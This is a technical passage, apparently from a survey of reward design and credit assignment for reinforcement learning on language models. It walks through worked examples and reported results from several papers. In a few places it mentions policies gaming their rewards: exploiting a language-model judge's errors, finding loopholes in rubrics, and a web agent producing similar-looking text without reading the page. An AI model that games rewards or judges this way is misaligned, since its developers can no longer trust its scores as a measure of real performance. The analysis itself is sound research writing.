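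Tang and colleagues do report that JEPO beat SFT at predicting written proofs. They trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so the benefit of reasoning may take a lot of compute to appear. The benefit may also be small, because a long proof already contains its own working, and much of its text is hard to predict because of wording that reasoning can't determine. Neither result shows that the model's own proofs became more correct, since both studies measured how well it predicted proofs written by others.

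A developer can detect the collapse by tracking reasoning length and by comparing the reference answer's probability with and without the reasoning. If the two probabilities are equal, the reasoning is not helping the model predict the answer.

These rewards also do little for credit assignment. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability to make finer distinctions than a verifier's 0 or 1 and describes the signal as dense, but it is still one number per response. Measuring the probability after each step and rewarding the change would separate sound steps from mistakes.

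### Similarity to the expert's steps

If the demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, a developer can score each step the model writes against the expert's. The developer splits a demonstration into steps, gives the model the question and the expert's steps so far, and rewards the model according to how closely its next step matches the expert's. The model gets feedback at every step, even on problems it never solves in full. "Supervised Reinforcement Learning: From Expert Trajectories to Step-wise Reasoning" (October 2025) uses this general approach.

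The weakness lies in the measure of similarity. A common one counts matching characters in order, doubles the count and divides by the combined length of both texts. Compare two attempts with the expert's "5 × 12 = 60":

| Step | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 22 = 110 | No | 0.78 |
| 5 × (1.2 × 10) = 60 | Yes | 0.73 |

The mistake scores higher than the correct alternative because it looks more like the demonstration.

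Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *WorkForceAgent-R1*, saw the consequences in a web agent that fills in forms, sorts lists and orders items in workplace software. Scripts supplied the demonstrations. At each step the agent read the page and its own previous actions, reasoned, and chose the next action, such as clicking a particular button. Zhuang and colleagues compared three rewards:

| Reward | How it scores an action | What happened |
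|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 if the action and its details match exactly, 0.1 if only the type of action matches | Stable training and the best performance |
| Fully dense | Text similarity to the demonstrated action | The agent repeated the commonest action, and its responses shrank almost to nothing |
| Piecewise dense | Exact match for the type of action, text similarity for the details | The agent kept writing actions after the point where it should have stopped |

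The sparse reward also included 0.1 for the right format and a penalty of 0.9 for text after the action. With the fully dense reward, the average reward quickly reached about 0.6, then swung widely. Anyone who looked only at the early part of the curve would have thought training was going well.

GRPO can make the problem worse. Suppose the correct action is `click('a517')`. The wrong action `click('a324')` shares 10 of its 13 characters with it and scores 0.77, while `click('a317')`, which is just as wrong, scores 0.92. If a group contains two of each wrong action, dividing by the standard deviation turns this meaningless gap into advantages of −1 and +1, the same advantages that two wrong and two right answers would get. The sparse reward would give all four actions the same score and leave the policy unchanged. Over many pages, the similarity reward favours whichever text resembles the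 correct actions most on average, and the agent can write that text without reading the page.

With the sparse reward, the 7-billion-parameter agent completed 39.6 per cent of tasks on the WorkArena benchmark, compared with 27.3 per cent after SFT and 9.4 per cent before training. The sparse reward still comes from demonstrations and assumes that each step has one right action, but it gives very little credit for near misses.

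Partial credit for similar text can work when the text itself is the goal. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce an exact film quotation. With a reward of 1 for the quotation and 0 otherwise, a model that initially produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned after a plateau of 40 steps, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned. Clay and colleagues then based the reward on edit distance, the number of character changes that separate the output from the target. They conclude that RL with a dense and correct reward can teach behaviour the original model almost never shows. Edit distance is correct here because any change that brings the text closer to the quotation is progress, whereas choosing a web-page button whose number is close to the right one is not.

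### Turning a reference answer into a checklist

An essay or a piece of medical advice has no single right wording, but a good example still shows what an answer should contain. A rubric lists these qualities, and a language model acts as a judge and checks each one. The reward is often a weighted share of the items that response $y$ satisfies:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

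where $c_k$ is 1 if the judge finds item $k$ in the response and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight.

For the pay problem, a rubric might give 2 points for paying 40 hours at $10, 1 for counting five overtime hours, 4 for an overtime rate of $12, and 3 for the total of $460. The solution with "5 × 22" would score 0.3 because it still earns the points for regular pay and overtime hours. The one that writes the rate as "(1.2 × 10)" would get the full score of 1 because that expression equals 12.

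According to Cai and colleagues, *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues uses a strong language model to write rubrics in advance and a judge to apply them to tasks without a verifier. Clay and colleagues used a similar method on one competition problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Their judge gave partial credit for any of five key parts of the correct solution. They chose a single problem so that they could make the reward accurate. This is a best case, because a developer with thousands of questions can't check every rubric by hand.

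A rubric written from one demonstration can turn the expert's habits, such as opening the last line with "Total earnings", into requirements. It can also omit a necessary requirement. If the judge checks only the listed items, a response that gives the overtime rate as "$12 or $22" and the total as "$460 or $510" could get full marks. Adding an item that requires a single total would prevent this, but the policy may then find another loophole.

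The judge also makes mistakes. Tang and colleagues avoided judges in training because they may be unreliable on long or specialised answers, and because a policy trained against a judge's scores can learn to exploit them. A judge that sees the reference answer has more information than one that sees only the question. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives its judge the reference and tells it to base its score on that solution, without a list of items. *AutoVerifier* (2026) addresses the narrower task of deciding whether two answers are equivalent, and reports 93.05 per cent accuracy over four benchmarks, higher than earlier verifiers.

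Even that error rate can matter in RL. Suppose a judge has a 7 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each incorrect answer, independently. In a group of eight incorrect answers, it has a 44 per cent chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65. The policy can learn to repeat the kinds of wrong answer that the judge consistently accepts, whereas random errors would average out over many questions.

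### One answer, one path or a list of qualities

| | Answer likelihood | Step similarity | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | One right answer, in nearly one wording | One right path | A complete list of qualities |
| Requirements | Questions with reference answers | Demonstrations divided into steps | Reference answers, a model to write the rubrics, and a judge |
| Best suited to | Reasoning that ends in a short phrase | Steps with a fixed form, scored by exact match | Open-ended answers with parts that a judge can check |
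| Sign of failure | Reasoning shrinks to a few tokens | The model repeats one step while its reward stays high | Rubric scores rise but independent readers see no improvement |

The choice of reward depends on which differences from the demonstration are harmless. Answer likelihood lets the model solve the pay problem by any route, but it can also reward bad reasoning that happens to lead to 460. Step similarity would penalise that reasoning if it looked different enough from the demonstration, but it would also penalise good alternatives. A rubric can allow different routes and wording if its author included the right items and the judge applies them correctly. For short factual answers, likelihood is the easiest of the three to try, because it needs neither worked solutions nor a judge.

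## Spreading one score over the tokens of a response

Rubrics, reward models and verifiers usually give a whole response one number. Several methods divide this number among the tokens, so that nobody has to label individual steps. If $R(x,y)$ is the score and $c_t$ is the share of token $t$, the shares should satisfy

$$\sum_t c_t = R(x,y).$$

As with the log-ratio rewards, splitting a response's score over its tokens leaves the best policy unchanged if the token rewards sum to that score and returns are undiscounted. This holds even for a random split, so a matching sum doesn't show that the right tokens get the credit.

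### Attention inside the reward model

When a transformer reads a response, each position draws information from earlier positions with weights called attention. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights as the shares. They take the last layer of the reward model, where the final token's representation produces the score, and average its attention over the layer's parallel sets of weights. After rescaling, the weights $\alpha_t$ on the response's tokens sum to one. The reward for token $t$ is

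$$c_t = \kappa\,\alpha_t R + (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R,$$

where $\kappa = 0$ gives the usual reward at the end and $\kappa = 1$ spreads all of it.

The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method costs almost nothing. It does require the policy and the reward model to use the same tokenizer. Chan and colleagues compared it with two alternatives under PPO. These are the average rewards during training:

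| Task and policy | All at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, runs that split the score by attention shares matched the best reward of the end-only runs in fewer than half the steps. In dialogue, the resulting model won 69 per cent of comparisons with the end-only model, as judged by AlpacaEval.

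However, equal shares achieved most of the reward gain in dialogue, even though they contain no information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues lengthened the film reviews to up to 160 tokens, runs with the reward at the end often failed, while all the dense versions, including equal shares, stayed stable. For long responses, some of the benefit evidently comes simply from spreading the reward, which makes the critic's predictions easier.

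Attention weights are never negative, so each token's share of the score has the same sign as the total. If a reward model scores the faulty pay solution at −4, even the correct first step receives part of the penalty.

### Shapley values and the overtime mistake

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, allow shares of either sign. They use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are $N$ pieces of text, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The value $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response with only the pieces in $S$ present and blanks elsewhere. The share of piece $i$ is

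$$c_i = \sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of all pieces. This is the average change in score when piece $i$ joins, over every order in which the pieces could join.

Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores to parts of the faulty pay solution:

| Steps present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One (40 × 10) | +2 |
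| Two (5 × 22) | −4 |
| Three (the total, 510) | 0 |
| One and two | −2 |
| One and three | +2 |
| Two and three | −6 |
| All three | −4 |

Step one adds 2 whenever it joins. Step two costs 4 if it joins before step three and 6 if it joins after, so its average is −5. Step three costs nothing before step two and 2 after it, for an average of −1. Here is the same total under four different splits, with attention weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

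| Split | Step one | Step two | Step three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −4 |
| Attention | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −4 |
| Shapley | +2 | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Change in score as each step is added | +2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

I weighted the attention towards the end because Cao and colleagues saw this pattern. In their film review example, the attention method gave much of the credit to the final full stop. The Shapley method gave "moving" a reward of +4.0 and penalised the phrase "disturbing to sit through".

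An exact calculation needs $2^N$ scores, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 tokens. Cao and colleagues approximate it by grouping the pieces and including or excluding whole groups, which reduces the number of scores needed to the order of $N^2$. With a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries, 1,000 training steps still took 48 GPU hours when every token was a player. Using phrases as the players took 7 hours and reached a similar reward, though they compared only one run of each.

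Their final rewards on test data were:

| Task and policy | All at the end | Equal shares | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Shapley training improved quality modestly. Language-model judges preferred the Shapley-trained model to the one rewarded only at the end for 61.2 per cent of summaries and 56.3 per cent of dialogue responses. It beat the model trained with attention shares in 60.3 and 54.9 per cent of comparisons, respectively.

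The film-review and dialogue experiments used Chan and colleagues' code, yet the ranking of equal shares and the end-only reward reversed on both tasks. This may be because one table gives averages over training and the other gives results for the final model. I would not read much into a half-point difference in either table.

The method suits a reward model that gives sensible scores to text with gaps, but not a verifier that checks only the final number. Such a verifier accepts the correct pay solution whenever step three is present, so step three would get all the credit.

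### When does the best policy stay the same?

Both papers invoke potential-based shaping, but Cao and colleagues' proof requires only that the totals match. The proof fails if returns are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward given 20 tokens earlier counts 2.8 times as much, so the policy gains from text that shifts credit to earlier tokens.

Adding the attention shares to the full score, instead of dividing the score among the tokens, doubles the total reward. This has the same effect as halving $\beta$ if there is a KL penalty, and otherwise doesn't change the best policy. Chan and colleagues state their theorem for this version, but they kept the total reward constant in their experiments.

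Attention and Shapley shares cause another, subtler problem in PPO. An early token's share depends on what the policy writes later, but PPO credits each token only with rewards from that token onwards. Suppose the policy can finish the same opening in two ways, both worth 10 in total. With a plain ending, the opening and the ending get 5 each. A showy ending draws attention away from the opening, so the opening gets 2 and the ending gets 8. From the point where the responses diverge, the return is 5 for the plain ending and 8 for the showy one, so training favours the showy ending even though the responses are equally good. The theorem covers the total reward, but it does not make this update correct.

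Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because each reward depends only on the text so far. Chan and colleagues' potential includes the final score, so it is not a function of the state alone. A split that does qualify is the change in score from one prefix to the next,

$$c_t = R(x,y_{\le t}) - R(x,y_{<t}),$$

which is the last row of the table of splits. *RED* (2024) builds on such differences and reports consistent improvements over rewards at the end, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It relies on the reward model to judge unfinished responses, though. In a later comparison, described below, it did much worse than GRPO.

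### The gradient of the reward model

A reward model is a differentiable network, so one backward pass shows how its score would change if the vector representing each token moved slightly. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use this to estimate the effect of choosing a different token. Let $W_b$ be the reward model's input vector for token $b$, and let $e_t$ be the vector at position $t$. The estimated advantage of $b$ over the policy's average choice is

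$$C_t(b) = \Big\langle \nabla_{e_t} R,\; W_b - \sum_c \pi(c\mid s_t)\,W_c \Big\rangle.$$

They then ask how the score would respond if training raised the probability of the token $a_t$ that the policy actually wrote. Raising one probability lowers the others, which gives

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,C_t(a_t) - \sum_b \pi(b\mid s_t)^2\,C_t(b)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the reward scale that GRPO divides by. If $A$ is the response's GRPO advantage, token $t$ receives

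$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{\exp(A d_t/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(A d_j/\tau)}.$$

The weights average one, and in the main experiments Hu and colleagues choose $\tau$ to keep them between 0.25 and 4.

The faulty pay solution has $A = -1$, and its three steps can be treated as tokens. If $d$ is +0.5 for the sound first step, −0.5 for "5 × 22" and 0 for the addition, the advantages at $\tau = 1$ are −0.56, −1.52 and −0.92. The mistake gets 2.7 times the penalty of the sound step, but the sound step still gets a penalty because the weights cannot change the sign of $A$.

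This method redistributes the advantage rather than the reward, so the rule about equal totals does not apply. Because the weights depend on the sampled token and the sign of $A$, the average update may no longer follow the gradient of the expected reward. Hu and colleagues prove that if the logits at each position could move independently, the predicted gain from a small update would be at least as large as GRPO's. Real updates, however, change all positions through shared parameters. In 100 single-step tests from one checkpoint, their update always had a larger first-order gain than GRPO's, and the prediction that assumes independent logits correlated with that gain at 0.62.

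They trained on 2,000 prompts with public reward models. Each cell shows the score with GRPO, then with the gradient weights:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base after SFT | 37.4 → 49.6 | 28.5 → 39.3 | 7.70 → 7.99 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 → 73.7 | 73.6 → 74.9 | 8.36 → 8.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 9.7 → 12.6 | 2.8 → 5.1 | 5.61 → 5.78 |
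| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 → 27.1 | 8.4 → 9.4 | 7.13 → 7.45 |

The gains on instruction-tuned Qwen are smaller than the variation between random seeds. The gain on Qwen3-14B-Base is large, and longer answers do not explain it, since the responses were shorter than GRPO's by the end of training. Seven people compared four methods on 120 prompts for this model. Gradient weights won on 65 per cent of the prompts, GRPO on 17 per cent, another gradient method on 15 per cent and *RED* on 3 per cent. Training with gradient weights took 5.7 to 9.1 per cent more GPU time than training with GRPO.

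The ablations on the same model test whether the weights land on the right tokens:

| Version | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Gradient weights | 49.6 |
| GRPO | 37.4 |
| The same weights, shuffled within each response | 32.6 |
| *RED* | 13.2 |
| SFT only | 7.0 |
| Weights from the size of the gradients, ignoring direction | 1.5 |

Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights, so the gain it removes must have come from those positions. The last row shows that a bad weighting can be far worse than a uniform one.

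The method needs access to the reward model's gradients, and the reward model must use the same vocabulary as the policy. It also pushes the policy directly towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so a developer should check whether an independent judge's scores rise with the reward.

### Learning token scores from outcome labels

Instead of dividing the output of an existing reward model, a developer can train one whose score is already a sum over tokens. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses a log-ratio, as the SFT-derived rewards do, but trains it on whether each response was correct:

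$$R_\phi(x,y) = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

With a label $l$ of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the cross-entropy version minimises $-l\log\sigma(R_\phi) - (1-l)\log(1-\sigma(R_\phi))$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. After training, each term of the sum $R_\phi$ serves as an implicit process reward, so nobody has to label the steps.

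Why should the individual terms mean anything? Suppose the reference model finishes the response from position $t$ in every possible way, and we average $\exp(R_\phi/\beta)$ over these endings. The ratios for the tokens already written are fixed. The product of the later ratios averages to one, because weighting by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels the denominator and leaves probabilities under $\pi_\phi$ that sum to one. So

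$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R_\phi/\beta)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big] = \beta\sum_{i\le t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

The running total is a soft average of the scores still reachable, and each token's score is the change it makes to that average.

The paper *From r to Q\** (2024) gives a related reading in terms of the Q-function. With a KL penalty, the soft equations for inverse reinforcement learning become

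$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Rearranging the last equation gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The log-ratio of the optimal policy is therefore a soft advantage. If the reward comes only at the end, this advantage equals $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is potential-based shaping plus the final reward.

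The pay problem shows what "soft" does. Let the earlier invented chances of success be those of the reference model: 0.50 at the start, 0.60 after step one and 0.05 after "5 × 22". The scores for the faulty solution are:

| $\beta$ | Step one | 5 × 22 | The addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.09 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | +0.02 | −0.25 | −0.70 |

At $\beta = 1$ they are close to the true advantages of +0.10, −0.55 and −0.05. At $\beta = 0.1$ most of the blame moves to the addition, because the soft value is then close to the best outcome still possible, and the reference model recovers from the mistake one time in 20. Even a perfectly trained reward of this type can therefore assign blame misleadingly.

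A trained model is also far from perfect. The identity above holds for any two models, including untrained ones, so it shows only that the token scores agree with the model's own response scores. If every training response with "5 × 22" ends in 510, the model can fit the outcome labels equally well by lowering the probability of "22", of "510" or of both.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that its method outperforms the baselines on MATH with less development effort. Adding responses helped more than adding problems. Adding step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset brought no further improvement, which suggests that the outcome labels already supplied any useful information in the step labels.

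### PRIME and its relatives

PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, keeps training the reward model during RL, as R-AIRL does with its critic. Its loop, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) outlines, works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the policy and have a verifier label each one right or wrong.
2. Run the reward model and the reference model over the responses and take the log-ratio at every token.
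3. Update the reward model on the new labels.
4. Compute advantages from the rewards, update the policy and go back to step 1.

The earlier work used implicit rewards to evaluate finished responses. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) explains that PRIME uses them to compute advantages. This requires a second trainable model and an extra forward pass over each response, but no step labels.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) includes PRIME in a comparison of methods for training agents. PRIME raised the untrained model's scores on two measures, from 21.5 to 81.5 and from 47.3 to 91.3. This shows that the loop can train an agent well, but comparing it with an untrained model does not separate the effect of the token scores from that of RL in general.

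The same paper notes that PRIME works only with right-or-wrong outcomes. The paper's own method learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. It adds up the log-ratios over each whole action the agent takes, such as a tool call, and trains the reward model to give the better attempt the higher total. The reference is the policy from before the latest update.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminative model, which scores tokens instead of generating text. Separate scores avoid the competition between synonyms that Razin and colleagues found in log-ratios. But if the labels cover only whole responses, the ambiguity between "22" and "510" remains.

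### Following attention inside the policy

The policy's own attention can also supply token weights, with no reward model at all. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, treat the tokens as a network through which information flows from the question to the answer. Let $W_{ik}$ be the attention that a later token $k$ pays to token $i$. Working backwards from the answer, they compute how much of each token's influence gets there:

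$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k),$$

with $h = 1$ at the end point. They then rescale each link and send one unit of flow forwards from the question:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}, \qquad f(k) = \sum_{i<k} f(i)\,W'_{ik}.$$

Suppose "the" and "22" each attend to the question with weight 0.5, and the answer attends to "the" with weight 0.1 and to "22" with weight 0.9. Then $h$ is 0.1 for "the", 0.9 for "22" and 0.5 for the question. The rescaled links carry 10 per cent of the flow through "the" and 90 per cent through "22".

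The 40 per cent of tokens with the most flow get 1.5 times the usual GRPO advantage, and the advantage for the rest is unchanged. This needs one extra forward pass per response and adds 2.1 to 4.5 per cent to training time. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last three columns differ only in which tokens get the extra weight.

| Model and length limit | GRPO | Random tokens | Highest attention | Highest flow |
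|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1K tokens | 37.1 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8K tokens | 44.8 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1K tokens | 39.4 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K tokens | 50.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 52.5 |

The random-token column controls for update size, because the extra weight also makes the updates about 20 per cent larger overall. Weighting random tokens had almost no effect on the maths benchmarks. On the Countdown puzzle, it raised accuracy from 52.6 to 55.0 per cent, while flow weighting raised it to 63.2 per cent.

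The gain depends on the settings. For the 4-billion-parameter model at the shorter limit, a multiplier of 2 lowered the average to 33.3 and weighting tokens by their raw flow lowered it to 28.7, both below plain GRPO. Dong and colleagues report these tests on the same benchmarks as the main results, so part of the gain may come from picking the setting that scored best on those benchmarks.

The method suits tasks with a clearly marked answer, because the flow needs an endpoint. Like the gradient weights, it changes the update without preserving the objective. It also cannot distinguish a sound step from a mistake, so in a failed response, a correct calculation that feeds into the answer is penalized more.

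### Influence on a score is not the same as causing the result

To test whether high-flow tokens matter, Dong and colleagues blocked other tokens from attending to a fifth of the tokens and let the model regenerate:

| Blocked tokens | Answer changed (%) | Correctness changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 29.5 | 4.5 |
| Lowest flow | 14.9 | 0.5 |

Information clearly passes through these tokens on its way to the answer, but many of them are punctuation marks and line breaks. Extra weight on high-flow delimiters alone gave an average of 38.8, close to the full method's 39.4, while extra weight on high-flow content words alone gave 37.6. A line break may carry information without being a decision that made the answer right or wrong. If the policy writes it with a probability of 0.99, there is also little left to learn, because the gradient of its log-probability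 with respect to its own logit is only 0.01. It is therefore unclear why the extra weight helps.

Zhang defines a token's causal credit by comparing the token with a stated alternative at the same point in the response. The same policy continues from each, and the credit is the difference in average final reward. Reward-model scores and policy ratios are only proxies for this difference until someone checks them against such continuations.

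In the pay problem, replacing "22" with "12" lets the policy go on to write 60 and 460, which raises its chance of success from 0.05 to 0.95. Shapley values measure the effect of removing "5 × 22 = 110" from the finished text while 510 stays. Gradients measure how the reward model's output would change if one token changed slightly and the others stayed the same. Both methods can point to the mistake, but neither lets the rest of the solution change. The causal comparison does, and it is simple in principle for text, but the policy has to write many more continuations.

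## Estimating how much each step helps

A developer can measure how much a step helps by having the policy finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. The credit for the step is the change in the success rate. If $s_i$ is the text before step $i$, then

$$\hat V(s_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad c_i = \hat V(s_{i+1}) - \hat V(s_i),$$

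where $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ are continuations sampled from $s_i$, and $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Averages of random samples like $\hat V$ are called Monte Carlo estimates. They require a verifier but no labels for the steps.

Suppose the policy writes four continuations from each cut in the faulty pay solution:

| Cut | Correct continuations | Estimated value | Credit for the step just written |
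|---|---|---|---|
| Before step one | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | – |
| After 40 × 10 = 400 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| After 5 × 22 = 110 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| After 400 + 110 = 510 | None needed, the answer is wrong | 0 | −0.25 |

As with potential-based shaping, the credits add up to the final result minus the starting value, here −0.5.

The mistake gets the largest penalty, but the correct addition also loses 0.25. The first section assumed true chances of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.05 at the three cuts, which would give the addition only −0.05. That small penalty is fair, since writing 510 as the answer removes the last chance to notice the mistake. The other 0.20 is sampling error. One of the four continuations after "5 × 22" happened to recover, which moved part of the penalty from the mistake to the addition.

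At a true chance of 0.5, the standard error of a value is 0.25 with four continuations, 0.17 with nine and 0.03 with 256.

### Estimates made during training

VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses these estimates in place of PPO's critic. It samples nine continuations at each step boundary and gives every token in a step the same advantage. It uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them. Everything else is the same as in PPO, including the settings, which were tuned for PPO.

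VinePPO trained both DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B to higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO did on both GSM8K and MATH. It matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates for the larger model and 9 times fewer for the smaller one, and in less total time despite the extra sampling. Accuracy also rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

To see why the critic did worse, they ran 256 continuations from each step and treated the average return as the step's true value. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method could pick the best. The critic barely beat chance on this test, although it explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns, which would normally indicate a good critic. A critic can probably explain that much variance by learning which problems are easy, even if it can't compare two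 steps in the same problem.

VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but they are less accurate for states where the outcome is uncertain. With nine continuations, the closest possible estimates to 0.5 are 4/9 and 5/9, so the estimate for a state with a true value of exactly 0.5 is always off by more than 0.05. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from states where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. For an uncertain state, the credit for a single step has a standard error of about 0.24, while most steps in the paper's MATH sample changed the chance of success very little. Training can still work because the errors average out over many responses.

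### Training a model to predict the values

The continuations can also be generated before RL to train a process reward model. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a separate 7-billion-parameter model to generate eight continuations per step. It considered both a soft label, which is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if any of them succeeds.

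In the pay example, the three steps would get soft labels of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, but hard labels of 1, 1 and 0. The step "5 × 22" gets a hard label of 1 because one continuation recovered from the error. Taking more samples makes this kind of mislabelling more likely. If the chance of recovery is 0.05, at least one continuation succeeds 19 per cent of the time with four samples and 34 per cent with eight.

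Wang, Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations, hard labels matched the hand labels 86 per cent of the time, and agreement fell as the number of continuations grew. That figure came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so it may overstate the accuracy of the labels they trained on. They used hard labels anyway, because these were easier to train on and worked about as well.

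They then trained two models with PPO, giving a reward at the end of every step. For comparison, they also used a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | SFT | Reward for the outcome | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
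| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were weak by current standards. They also show that a fixed reward model can become less useful as the policy improves, because its step scores still reflect what an older model could do. Before RL, choosing among Mistral's MATH answers with the process reward model gave 37.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 35.1 per cent for a majority vote. After RL, the majority vote was better, with 42.3 per cent compared with 41.1 per cent for the reward model.

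### What people mark when they label steps

People can label the steps instead. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that had wrong answers.

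The labels stopped at the first mistake, so in the pay problem, step one would be positive, step two would be negative, and the addition would get no label. A Monte Carlo estimate instead measures what this policy is likely to do next, whether or not the step is valid.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the probability that all its steps were correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples gave the right answer on 78.2 per cent of a 500-problem subset of MATH. On 234 newer exam questions in maths and science, the same method got 72.9 per cent right, compared with 63.8 for an outcome reward model and 61.3 for a majority vote. They did not use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results support using step labels to choose answers but do not show that the labels work as rewards.

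Labelling schemes also differ in what they count as a "correct" step. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check the logic, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error, counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference but has not tested that explanation. Faulty translations can also produce wrong labels. One step correctly used the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but it was labelled "incorrect" because the Lean version named the rule in a form the library did not accept.

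For search agents, how well labelling models agree depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared its labelling model with a stronger one using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which the models labelled by whether the step added "new useful information". With agreement that low, a reward for reasoning steps would mostly train the policy to match judgments particular to one labeller.

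### High value is not the same as high progress

Math-Shepherd's score for a step estimates the chance of success after it. This score is a value, and it depends heavily on how likely success was before the step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward should instead be the change in the chance of success. Suppose one step lowers that chance from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in another partial solution raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. The first step has the higher value, but rewarding the change gives it −0.05 and the second step +0.20.

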